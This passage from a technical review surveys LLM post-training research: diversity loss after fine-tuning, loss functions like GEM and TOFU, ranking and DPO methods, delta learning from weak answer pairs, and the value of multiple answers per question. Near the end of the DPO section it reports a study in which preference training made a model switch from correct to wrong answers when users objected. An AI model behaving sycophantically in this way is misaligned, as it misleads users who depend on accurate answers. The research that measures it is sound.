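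Larger training runs also show a substantial loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. One version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces removed an average of 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning across 15 tasks, which included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. The researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

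Another version, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including three GPT models. This restored some of the diversity Think had lost, leaving Instruct 38% below the base model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers who care about variety should avoid relying on one or two teachers. The comparison can't prove this, since the two datasets also differ in content and format. Instruct's advantage also disappeared after preference training and reinforcement learning, which left Think 62% below the base model and Instruct 66% below.

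Counting different words would have missed much of this loss of variety. On creative writing prompts, Think used a more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning. Another model judged Think's stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, but a reader who asks for sixteen gets only two or three that are really different.

On tasks where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the diversity lost because the model gave fewer wrong answers from the diversity lost because its correct answers became more alike. The second kind accounted for less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with strict format requirements.

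Repeated attempts also help less when a model's answers vary little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, choosing the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

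None of these experiments varied the number of answers per instruction alone. The measured losses therefore combine the effects of single answers, narrow teachers, repeated passes over the data and the disappearance of rambling. The theory suggests that single answers contribute, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

### Changing the loss to keep the alternatives

With only one answer per instruction, a developer can still change how much training lowers the probability of the alternatives. Li, Chen and colleagues start from a simple rule that takes probability only from the student's most probable token and stops once the teacher's token is the most probable. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the target. The first token loses probability to the third until another token becomes the most probable, and this repeats until the third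 is the most probable. The student then produces the teacher's token when it picks the most probable one, but the other tokens remain possible. Their method, GEM, is a smoother version of this rule that takes most from the strongest competitors and little from the rest.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 examples from a mixture of teachers. The entropy of the student's next-token probabilities averaged 0.42 with the standard loss and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, a single attempt succeeded about equally often (32.7% and 32.6%), but with 100 attempts per problem, the student solved 82.5% of the problems with GEM and 75.5% with the standard loss, so the extra variety evidently included correct programs. The student also kept more of what it already knew with GEM, as its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 with the standard loss.

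Klypa and Cherednichenko later found a simpler description of GEM. They proved that it is equivalent to applying the standard loss to a sharpened copy of the student's probabilities. The sharpened copy learns to fit the file, and the probabilities from which the student actually draws its answers remain flatter. They then added a weight that gives more attention to tokens the student still considers unlikely, so that it doesn't neglect rare patterns in the data, and called the combination TOFU. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Alpaca's file, again on the short prompts, show what each method gains and costs:

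| Training | Overlap between answers (lower is more varied) | Quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Standard loss | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The last method, λ-PR, is an earlier loss that can trade quality for diversity. Its answers have almost nothing in common but are worse than the base model's, so low overlap alone doesn't make a method good. TOFU gives up a little quality for a lot of variety. In mathematics, it made students more likely to find a correct solution in at least one of several attempts, although the average attempt was usually no better and sometimes worse. The most extreme case was on GSM8K, where Qwen-2.5-Math-7B's chance of at least one success rose from 81.7% to 88.0% but its average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, so a person who asks only once would prefer the standard loss.

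Variety can be more valuable if reinforcement learning follows, since a model can only be rewarded for solutions it tries. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages diversity selectively, depending on how much room for exploration there is at each token. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score after reinforcement learning by 2.06 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.20 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gains are modest, but the method adds almost no computation to training.

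Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replace the training target instead. They show the model the instruction together with the file's answer and record its probabilities for every next token along that answer. Then they train the same model, without the answer in its prompt, to match those probabilities by forward KL. If the model has seen the answer "Walk for half an hour a day", it should give "Walk" a high probability as the first word, but it may still give some probability to "Eat" and "Sleep". On Qwen and Llama models, this method led to higher accuracy on the new tasks than standard fine-tuning and generally did less damage to other abilities.

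These methods preserve alternatives from the student's pretraining. If the base model already gives C a reasonable probability, GEM or Zhu and colleagues' soft targets can prevent training on A from erasing C. But the student can't learn from these methods that the teacher would sometimes have written C, or that people would have preferred it.

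## Does it help to show the student ranked answers?

A student trained on several answers ranked by quality can learn which one people would like best. Li and colleagues tested this in *Tuna*. They trained their own copy of Alpaca, then trained it further on four ranked answers per instruction. They used two sets of rankings, one based on the teacher's probabilities and the other on GPT-4's judgement.

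### Two ways to rank four answers

For the first method, probabilistic ranking, text-davinci-003 wrote four new answers to every instruction, and the API returned their log-probabilities. Every extra token lowers the log-probability of an answer, so long answers would nearly always come last. Li and colleagues therefore divided by a power of the length:

score = log p(answer | instruction) / length^1.3

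Dividing by the length itself would give the average log-probability per token. Dividing by the higher power favours long answers. For example, an answer of 50 tokens with a log-probability of −40 and one of 100 tokens with −80 both average −0.8 per token, but they score −0.25 and −0.20, so the longer one ranks first. The researchers chose 1.3 because it encouraged detailed answers. It also did as well as any other value they tried when they measured how well the resulting students predicted about 1,000 expert-written answers.

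For the second method, contextual ranking, the student wrote the four answers. If two were too similar, the student drew a new one at a higher temperature. GPT-4 then ranked the answers to 13,000 of the instructions. It first wrote its own answer for reference, then gave each of the student's answers up to five points for accuracy, five for detail and five for relevance or clarity. These rankings cover answers the student is likely to write, whereas it may never be able to produce the teacher's.

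The teacher's four answers to each of the 52,000 instructions cost about $275 in total, and GPT-4's rankings for 13,000 instructions cost about $380. Li and colleagues estimated that human rankings would cost $1,500 per thousand instructions, at 25 cents for each of the six pairs of answers. At that rate, human rankings for the same 13,000 instructions would have cost $19,500.

### The ranking loss

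The student trains on both kinds of ranking in the same way. Let v be the student's average log-probability per token for an answer. For each pair of answers, the loss is

loss = max(0, v(worse) − v(better) + 0.1 × difference in rank)

Suppose the student gives the best answer (rank 0) an average log-probability of −1.2 and the third-best (rank 2) an average of −1.0. It favours the lower-ranked answer by 0.2, and the required margin is another 0.2, so the loss is 0.4. Training raises the best answer's average and lowers the other's until the best answer leads by 0.2. The pair then has no further effect, whereas the ordinary fine-tuning loss keeps lowering the probability of the alternatives.

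The training program adds the losses for all six pairs to the ordinary loss on Alpaca's original answer. The ordinary loss keeps the student from fitting the ranking too closely. When Li and colleagues gave it little weight, the student's answers became long and detailed but were not always accurate.

### What the ranking added

The evaluation used three benchmarks. Super-NaturalInstructions has 119 varied test tasks, scored by word overlap with reference answers. LMentry has 25 tasks that are trivial for people, such as simple questions about words, and its score combines accuracy with robustness. Vicuna QA has 80 open questions, on which GPT-4 compared each student's answers with Alpaca's. People also ranked five systems' answers to these questions, with five points for first place and one for last.

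| Training | 119 tasks, no examples | 119 tasks, two examples | LMentry | Wins and losses against Alpaca | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 36.0 | 44.5 | 31.4 | – | 2.13 |
| Four extra answers, unranked | 34.7 | 45.7 | 33.9 | 42% / 53% | – |
| Ranked by teacher's probability | 39.4 | 43.9 | 35.0 | 68% / 27% | 2.98 |
| Ranked by GPT-4 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 32.2 | 74% / 20% | 3.15 |
| Both rankings (Tuna) | 38.7 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 86% / 10% | 3.80 |
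| Reinforcement learning (PPO-sim) | 31.9 | 37.5 | 27.8 | 79% / 16% | 2.95 |

The second row is the most important because its student, Alpaca-Mul, trained on the same four extra teacher answers as the student in the third row, but without their ranking. Alpaca-Mul improved on two measures, got worse on another and lost to Alpaca on Vicuna QA. That loss means little, since it was about 34 questions to 42. But the student trained with the ranking beat Alpaca by 68% to 27%, so the extra text alone can't explain the gain. The comparison is imperfect because Alpaca-Mul started from LLaMA and the ranked student from Alpaca.

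Tuna's advantage was large on open-ended questions and small elsewhere. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored only half a point higher than Alpaca on the 119 tasks. More data would probably not have helped much, because probabilistic ranking reached its full effect with 13,000 instructions on the first two benchmarks and 24,000 on Vicuna QA.

The order of the two stages also mattered. Students that trained on GPT-4's rankings first and the teacher's probabilities second did much worse on Vicuna QA, with 46% to 58% wins. Li and colleagues suggest that training on GPT-4's rankings had moved the student's writing too far from text-davinci-003's for it to learn easily from that model again.

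They also found a reason to distrust GPT-4 as a judge. They trained a small model to imitate its rankings and used it to rank answers to all 52,000 instructions. The small model picked up GPT-4's preference for longer answers. A student trained on the small model's rankings won 75% of the Vicuna QA comparisons, as good a result as with GPT-4's own rankings, but scored only 34.2 on the 119 tasks, below Alpaca. The damage evidently didn't show up in GPT-4's judgments. The human scores make it unlikely that Tuna's whole advantage came from this bias, although people can favor longer answers too.

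### Is a probable answer a good one?

GPT-4's rankings were reasonably close to people's, with a correlation of 0.72 on 50 instructions. Li and colleagues report no such check for rankings based on the teacher's probabilities. There is reason to doubt that these match people's rankings, because a log-probability measures how typical an answer is of the teacher. In the earlier example, people liked C best of the three answers, but the teacher was least likely to give it. If the answers are equally long, ranking by probability puts C last and trains the student to avoid it.

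The student improved anyway. Perhaps a good teacher's improbable answers contain more mistakes on average, or perhaps much of the improvement came from the length adjustment, which moved detailed answers up the ranking. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The method is also harder to use now because few of the leading closed models still return the probabilities it needs.

### Direct preference optimisation

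Other methods from 2023 also trained on rankings without reinforcement learning. *RRHF* (2023) used a similar pairwise loss, but combined it with fine-tuning on the highest-ranked answer instead of the original one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that became popular, known as DPO. It needs only preference pairs, each with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻.

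DPO starts from the same assumptions as RLHF. Every answer has a reward r, and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The aim of training is a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model p_ref, which is a frozen copy of the student before this stage. For any given reward, the best possible student is

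p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require adding up every possible answer, so RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the equation to express the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Z term is the same for both answers to an instruction, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Only probabilities that the student and its frozen copy can easily compute remain. Substituting them into the first formula gives the loss:

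loss = −log σ(β log(p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)))

At the start, the student is identical to its copy, so the difference inside σ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected one's by 5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the difference becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update's weight shrinks as the difference grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 here. The researchers found that the student could degenerate without this weight.

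However, the loss depends only on the difference. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 15, the loss is also 0.31. The student is then less likely to write either answer, and that probability has moved to other answers that nobody compared.

The reward formula implies that even if RLHF had trained text-davinci-003 perfectly, its log-probability for an answer would combine the answer's reward with how likely the answer was before RLHF. A fairer measure of quality would be how much RLHF raised the answer's probability, but calculating that also requires the earlier model's probabilities.

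### Pairs labelled by models

DPO made training on pairs of answers cheap, and so did using models to label the pairs. The best-known early collection, *UltraFeedback* (2023), has 64,000 prompts. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and how well they followed the instruction. A reward model trained only on these ratings agreed with human choices about 67% of the time on four benchmarks, over six points better than earlier open reward models.

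Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) combined this collection with DPO in *Zephyr*. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a base model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5-turbo. For DPO, they used the highest-rated of UltraFeedback's four answers as the chosen answer and a random one of the other three as the rejected answer, to keep the comparisons varied and hard. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips and needed no human labels.

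Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat scored 6.86 despite having ten times as many parameters and a large amount of human feedback. However, GPT-4 graded the benchmark and had also rated the training data, so Zephyr had been trained on the preferences of the model that graded it. Zephyr was still much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding. The researchers also tried DPO on the base model without any fine-tuning first, and it performed terribly, so preference pairs didn't replace example answers.

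### Learning from two weak answers

In these projects, strong models wrote or at least judged the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference pairs can improve a student even when both answers are worse than its own. They removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

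A toy experiment used a smaller Llama model that normally put about six bold headings in an answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote about four. After DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings was ranked above one with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the pairs reversed, it wrote about one.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived a formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that helps explain this. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, the student that minimises the DPO loss is

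p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × (chosen(y | x) / rejected(y | x))^(1/β)

In a simple example, a question has one good and one bad answer. The student gives the good answer 60% of the time, a weaker model 40% and an even weaker one 20%. Fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers would pull the student down towards 40%. If the weaker model instead writes the chosen answers and the weakest writes the rejected ones, with β at 1, the formula multiplies the student's probability of giving the good answer by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and the bad one by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After rescaling, the student gives the good answer 80% of the time. It learns from the difference between the two models, even though in 12% of the pairs the chosen answer is bad and the rejected one is good.

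Pan and colleagues were less optimistic, concluding from the same formula that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. They considered the case in which the student writes the rejected answers. In the example, the good answer's factor is then 0.4/0.6 and the student ends up at 40%, the same as with imitation. So the two results are compatible in theory, and the outcome depends largely on who writes the rejected answers.

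The experiments disagree more about how much the quality of each answer matters. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers consistently improved the student, while the quality of the rejected ones hardly mattered. Geng and colleagues compared 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models and measured the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers on a five-point scale. The student improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers made little further difference once the model that wrote them was about as good as the student. Both groups found that beyond some point, worse rejected answers add nothing. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) offers a reason based on the DPO loss. The student soon learns to separate a trivially bad answer from a good one, and the weight on that pair shrinks, falling below 1% by the time the difference inside σ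 reaches 5.

Geng and colleagues ran a practical test with Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o's ratings of strong models' answers. They replaced all of those answers with pairs from two small models, using Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as the chosen one and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as the rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the student's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original pairs raised it to 63.0. The new pairs needed no judge because the larger model's answer was always treated as better. GPT-4o's judgments matched this ranking 80.5% of the time.

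They also proved a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Training moves the student's parameters towards the better teacher's and away from the worse teacher's. The direction from the worse teacher's parameters to the better teacher's points partly towards the correct parameters, even if both teachers are poor. With many parameters, the teachers' remaining errors are rarely aligned with the student's own, so training usually improves the student if it stops early enough.

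*Olmo 3* (2025) applied the method to a reasoning model after imitation had stopped working. Further fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. The developers then used the same traces as chosen answers and paired them with rejected traces from Qwen3 0.6B, which scored 35.1. DPO on these pairs raised the student's average to 72.9. In another comparison, the benefit remained after reinforcement learning, with a student scoring 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it.

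For the Instruct version, which answers without a long reasoning trace, the developers also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models. At first this didn't help, apparently because the newer models in the pool were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. The pairs became useful when the developers always included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, whereas Zephyr chose the rejected answer at random. Among conversational pairs, they kept only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, so that the student wouldn't just learn to write longer answers.

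### What a pair teaches in reasoning

In mathematics, the natural way to build a pair is to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on four kinds of pairs, all written by one smaller model. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but scores across the four kinds ranged only from 71.9% to 73.0%, compared with about 71.1% before training. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones helped slightly.

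Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That may be true, but the reversed pairs don't support it well. Incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so training the student to prefer them should have hurt its performance. Some of these small gains may have come from the training itself, regardless of which solution was labeled as better.

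Their selection experiment is more convincing. A separate judge rated both solutions in each pair, for instance on whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose ratings differed most worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500. A wider gap between the two models that wrote the pairs barely affected results in mathematics but improved them in science and coding.

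Preferring a larger model's answer to a smaller model's doesn't always help the student. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) paired answers from two ZeroSearch models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and training on the pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Checking against the correct answers confirmed which model had done better in only 18% to 24% of the pairs studied, mostly because both were wrong. Geng and colleagues found that preferring Qwen 2.5 72B's answers to those of the 32B or 14B version also made their student worse, perhaps because the student learned to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

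### What else the two models differ in

The ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula applies to every difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including those nobody meant to teach. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) worked this out for style in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Suppose one model always writes the chosen answers and another always writes the rejected ones. If they use some feature, such as bullet points, with frequencies a and b, a program that looks only at this feature can guess the label with an accuracy of

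½ + ½ × |a − b|

For frequencies of 90% and 40%, the accuracy is 75%. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair.

Real pairs have strong shortcuts of this kind. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset where a judge chose between answers from many models, the chosen answer was longer in only 55%. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the chosen from the rejected answers to school mathematics problems.

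Curci and colleagues then trained students on both kinds of data. The judged dataset raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models left it roughly unchanged. Students trained on single-pair data learned to distinguish chosen from rejected answers much more accurately than those trained on judged data, but they gained less on the benchmarks, which suggests they had learned the shortcuts. Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, helped three of four students, but they remained well behind students trained on judged data.

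This conflicts with the results on Tülu 3, where training on answers from two small models worked as well as training on a judged dataset. The students, prompts and answer-writing models all differed between the studies, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

Two models' ranked answers can also pass on a trait that the answers themselves don't show. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers with lines such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Its DPO data contained no example of this behaviour, but Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in half of the data, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected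 ones.

Training only on that half produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so much of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected answers. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. Pairs of answers from many models, judged by GPT-4.1, raised the rate much less.

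## Do more answers per instruction help without a ranking?

A developer who has several answers to each instruction can also skip the ranking and include them all in the training data as ordinary examples. In theory this should help, since each extra answer lowers the chance that the data misses the teacher's best one. The evidence for everyday instructions is limited. Li and colleagues trained a student, Alpaca-Mul, with four extra unranked answers per instruction and got mixed results. Most later tests concern reasoning in mathematics, code and science, and their results range from a clear gain to none.

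### Trading questions for answers

The OpenThoughts project builds open datasets of reasoning traces. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose the project's data recipe. In one set of experiments, they asked DeepSeek-R1 for 1, 4 or 16 answers to each question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results. Every training set had 31,600 examples, so one with 16 answers per question had about 2,000 questions. They also varied how strictly they removed duplicate questions, because a question that appears three times gets three answers even if each copy is answered once.

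With science questions, the students' average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Duplicate questions | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points, so most of these differences could be noise. For code, the combinations also scored about the same. For mathematics, four answers per question did best and sixteen came second. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen for all three subjects because it produces a much larger dataset from a limited supply of good questions. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. That gap reflects better questions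 and a different teacher as well as the extra answers.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested the same trade-off over a much wider range. They had a small Qwen3 teacher make 64,000 attempts for each dataset, ranging from 4 attempts at each of 16,000 mathematics problems to 128 attempts at each of 500. After discarding wrong solutions, they trained four base models on each dataset. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks hardly differed between datasets.

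However, all of those benchmarks resemble the training problems, and a narrow set of questions may hurt performance more on unfamiliar tasks. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Lin and colleagues found that varied prompts are critical for generalisation.

In both experiments, each additional answer replaced a new question. The results suggest that an additional answer helps about as much as a new question. Neither experiment tested what happens when a developer keeps all the questions and pays for more answers.

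### Adding answers to the same questions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenMMReasoner*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text as the student. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same pool of about 103,000 questions once, twice, four times or eight times. The researchers kept only traces whose final answer passed both a rule-based check and another model's judgement. The student's average score on three visual mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.5 with one answer per question to 52.7 with two, 52.9 with four and 55.2 with eight.

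Part of this gain may come from extra problems. If the teacher solves a problem 20% of the time, the problem has a 20% chance of entering the file after one attempt and an 83% chance after eight. More sampling therefore adds harder problems as well as more solutions to easy ones.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found a large gain in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They built seven training files of increasing size from DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics and coding problems. The last two files had similar sets of problems, but the final one had nearly twice as many answers to each. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3% to 49.3% between these two files.

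The contrary result comes from Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*. Their teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained by reinforcement learning, attempted 12,000 mathematics problems eight times each. It solved 8,739 of them at least once and gave 57,380 correct answers in all. The researchers trained five students on all of these answers, then trained them again from the start on one random correct answer per problem. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was:

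| Student | Before training (%) | One answer per problem (%) | All correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 18.0 | 23.2 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 48.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 75.7 | 74.9 |

Only Gemma clearly benefited from training on six or seven answers per problem instead of one. The other differences are at most 1.3 points, and each figure comes from a single training run, so they could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the learning rates by testing them on the full file, which should have given that file an advantage.

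### Why the results differ

A larger file usually means more training. Tiwari and colleagues went through each file once in batches of 256 examples, so their students trained for about 224 updates with all the answers and 34 with one per problem. The additional updates didn't help four of the students. For Gemma, which started at 3.8%, they may explain the whole gain. A fairer comparison would have used six or seven passes through the smaller file to match the number of updates.

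In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) suggest that repetition could have had the same effect. They kept the number of updates fixed at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. The base version of Olmo 3 7B scored 11.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after one pass over 51,200 reasoning traces. It scored 34.0% after 16 passes over 3,200 of the same traces. Much of the difference came from the model learning to finish its answers. Across the benchmarks, it finished 24% of them after one pass and 89% after 32 passes.

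With repeated passes over the file, the student's chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem at least once in 16 tries also rose, from 47% to 80%, even though repetition might be expected to make its attempts more alike. The gains stopped when the student had practically memorised the file.

Extra updates don't explain the other results as easily. Liu and colleagues trained on each file until accuracy levelled off, which took five or six passes, and the file with more answers still gave higher accuracy. *OpenMMReasoner* also trained every student to convergence. In both projects, the students therefore seem to have learned something from the new answers that they wouldn't have learned from more passes over the old ones.

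Tiwari and colleagues' students may have had little left to learn from this teacher. Another of their experiments used only 519 answers, all to problems the teacher had solved on every attempt. On average, six passes over these worked about as well as two passes over answers to all 10,897 problems the teacher had ever solved during its own training. If twenty times as many problems made little difference, it isn't surprising that six more answers per problem didn't either. Qwen3-4B is also the base model the teacher was made from. *OpenMMReasoner*'s teacher, by contrast, was more than 30 times the size of its student.

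Answer length may also affect whether more answers help. Tiwari and colleagues' teacher wrote about 600 tokens per answer, whereas Liu and colleagues removed many of the problems that DeepSeek-R1 had answered in 2,000 tokens or fewer. Two short solutions to the same equation are probably near copies, but traces of 10,000 tokens can differ in their ideas, mistakes and corrections.

*CoScale-RL* (2026) offers some support for this. It collected ten correct solutions from QwQ-32B to each of 90 combinatorics and probability problems, then trained students on between one and ten solutions per problem. Each solution had about 10,000 tokens before the final answer. Even after training on these problems, students failed some of them in all 16 attempts until they had seen several solutions. But here too, the number of training updates grew with the number of solutions, and none of these studies varied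 answer length alone.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Both *OpenMMReasoner* and Tiwari and colleagues discarded wrong answers, so this filter can't explain why one found a gain and the other mostly didn't. In this practice, known as rejection sampling, the teacher answers a question several times, a program checks the final results, and only the answers that pass go into the training data. According to *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026), Yuan and colleagues formalised this approach to fine-tuning in 2023, and it is now widespread. Discarding wrong answers has surprisingly little effect in mathematics.

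Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and compared ways of choosing half of them. Choosing at random gave an average score of 41.6, while having a GPT model verify the answers gave 40.0. Using all 63,200 gave 41.9, so doubling the data at that point raised the score by only 0.3 points. The best filters for code and science also did no better than keeping everything.

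Yu and colleagues trained some students only on wrong solutions and others only on correct ones. A teacher attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. They didn't just memorise the mistakes, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the training problems themselves rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones.

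Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns how to work through a problem, for example by breaking it into parts and carrying a derivation to the end. An arithmetic slip makes the final answer wrong but leaves most of the method intact. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on wrong traces often worked as well as training on right ones, or slightly better. They suggest that the wrong traces come from harder problems, which may make up for the errors.

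Tiwari and colleagues lost 3,261 of their 12,000 problems to filtering because the teacher never solved them, and those were presumably the hardest. Checking only the result can also let very poor text through. In their coding data, one response of 6,945 tokens contained a correct function followed by unrelated code for Android permissions. The tests ran only the function, but a student model would have trained on the whole response.

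These findings probably don't extend to factual questions. If a teacher gives the wrong rule in a short answer about tax law, the answer contains little sound reasoning for the student to learn from.

### Asking for different answers

Independent draws from one teacher often repeat the same solution in other words. Gurung and colleagues showed how little such draws can add, in a case where the teacher and the student were the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They selected programming problems that the model solved at most twice in 64 attempts and trained it on its own correct solutions. On similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, they measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded:

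| Training data | Solved within eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| 4 independent attempts per problem | 1.1 |
| 64 independent attempts per problem | 1.8 |
| 4 different approaches per problem | 7.6 |
| 4 different approaches, only wrong solutions kept | 5.4 |

The researchers first had the model list several ways to solve a problem. They then gave it one approach at a time as a hidden instruction and had it write a full solution as if the idea were its own. The training file contained the original problem and the solution but not the instruction. Four such solutions helped far more than 64 ordinary attempts, and the last row suggests that finding more correct solutions doesn't fully explain the difference. The absolute scores are low because the test included only problems that the model almost never solved.

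A developer who already has a large pool of answers can select for variety instead. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, wrote a program that labels the steps in each solution and compares their order, without calling a model. From one teacher's solutions, they made two files of equal size, one with widely differing steps and one with similar steps. They fine-tuned students on each file, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Students that started with the varied file solved 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points more problems within eight attempts than those that started with the similar file, averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks.

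The file of similar solutions was deliberately narrow, so developers should expect a smaller difference in practice. Still, their method also beat random selection on three public collections. The benefit may depend on the reinforcement learning. Before that stage, a student trained on varied solutions was slightly less accurate on average in one test, but it had a mix of successful and failed attempts on more problems, which reinforcement learning needs.

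### What to buy first

A developer with a fixed budget should probably start with good questions and one answer to each. In Guha and colleagues' tests, the best source of coding questions raised the average score 17 points above the worst. Choosing hard questions, or ones that drew long answers, added another four to six points over choosing at random. Changing the number of answers per question never made nearly as much difference at that scale.

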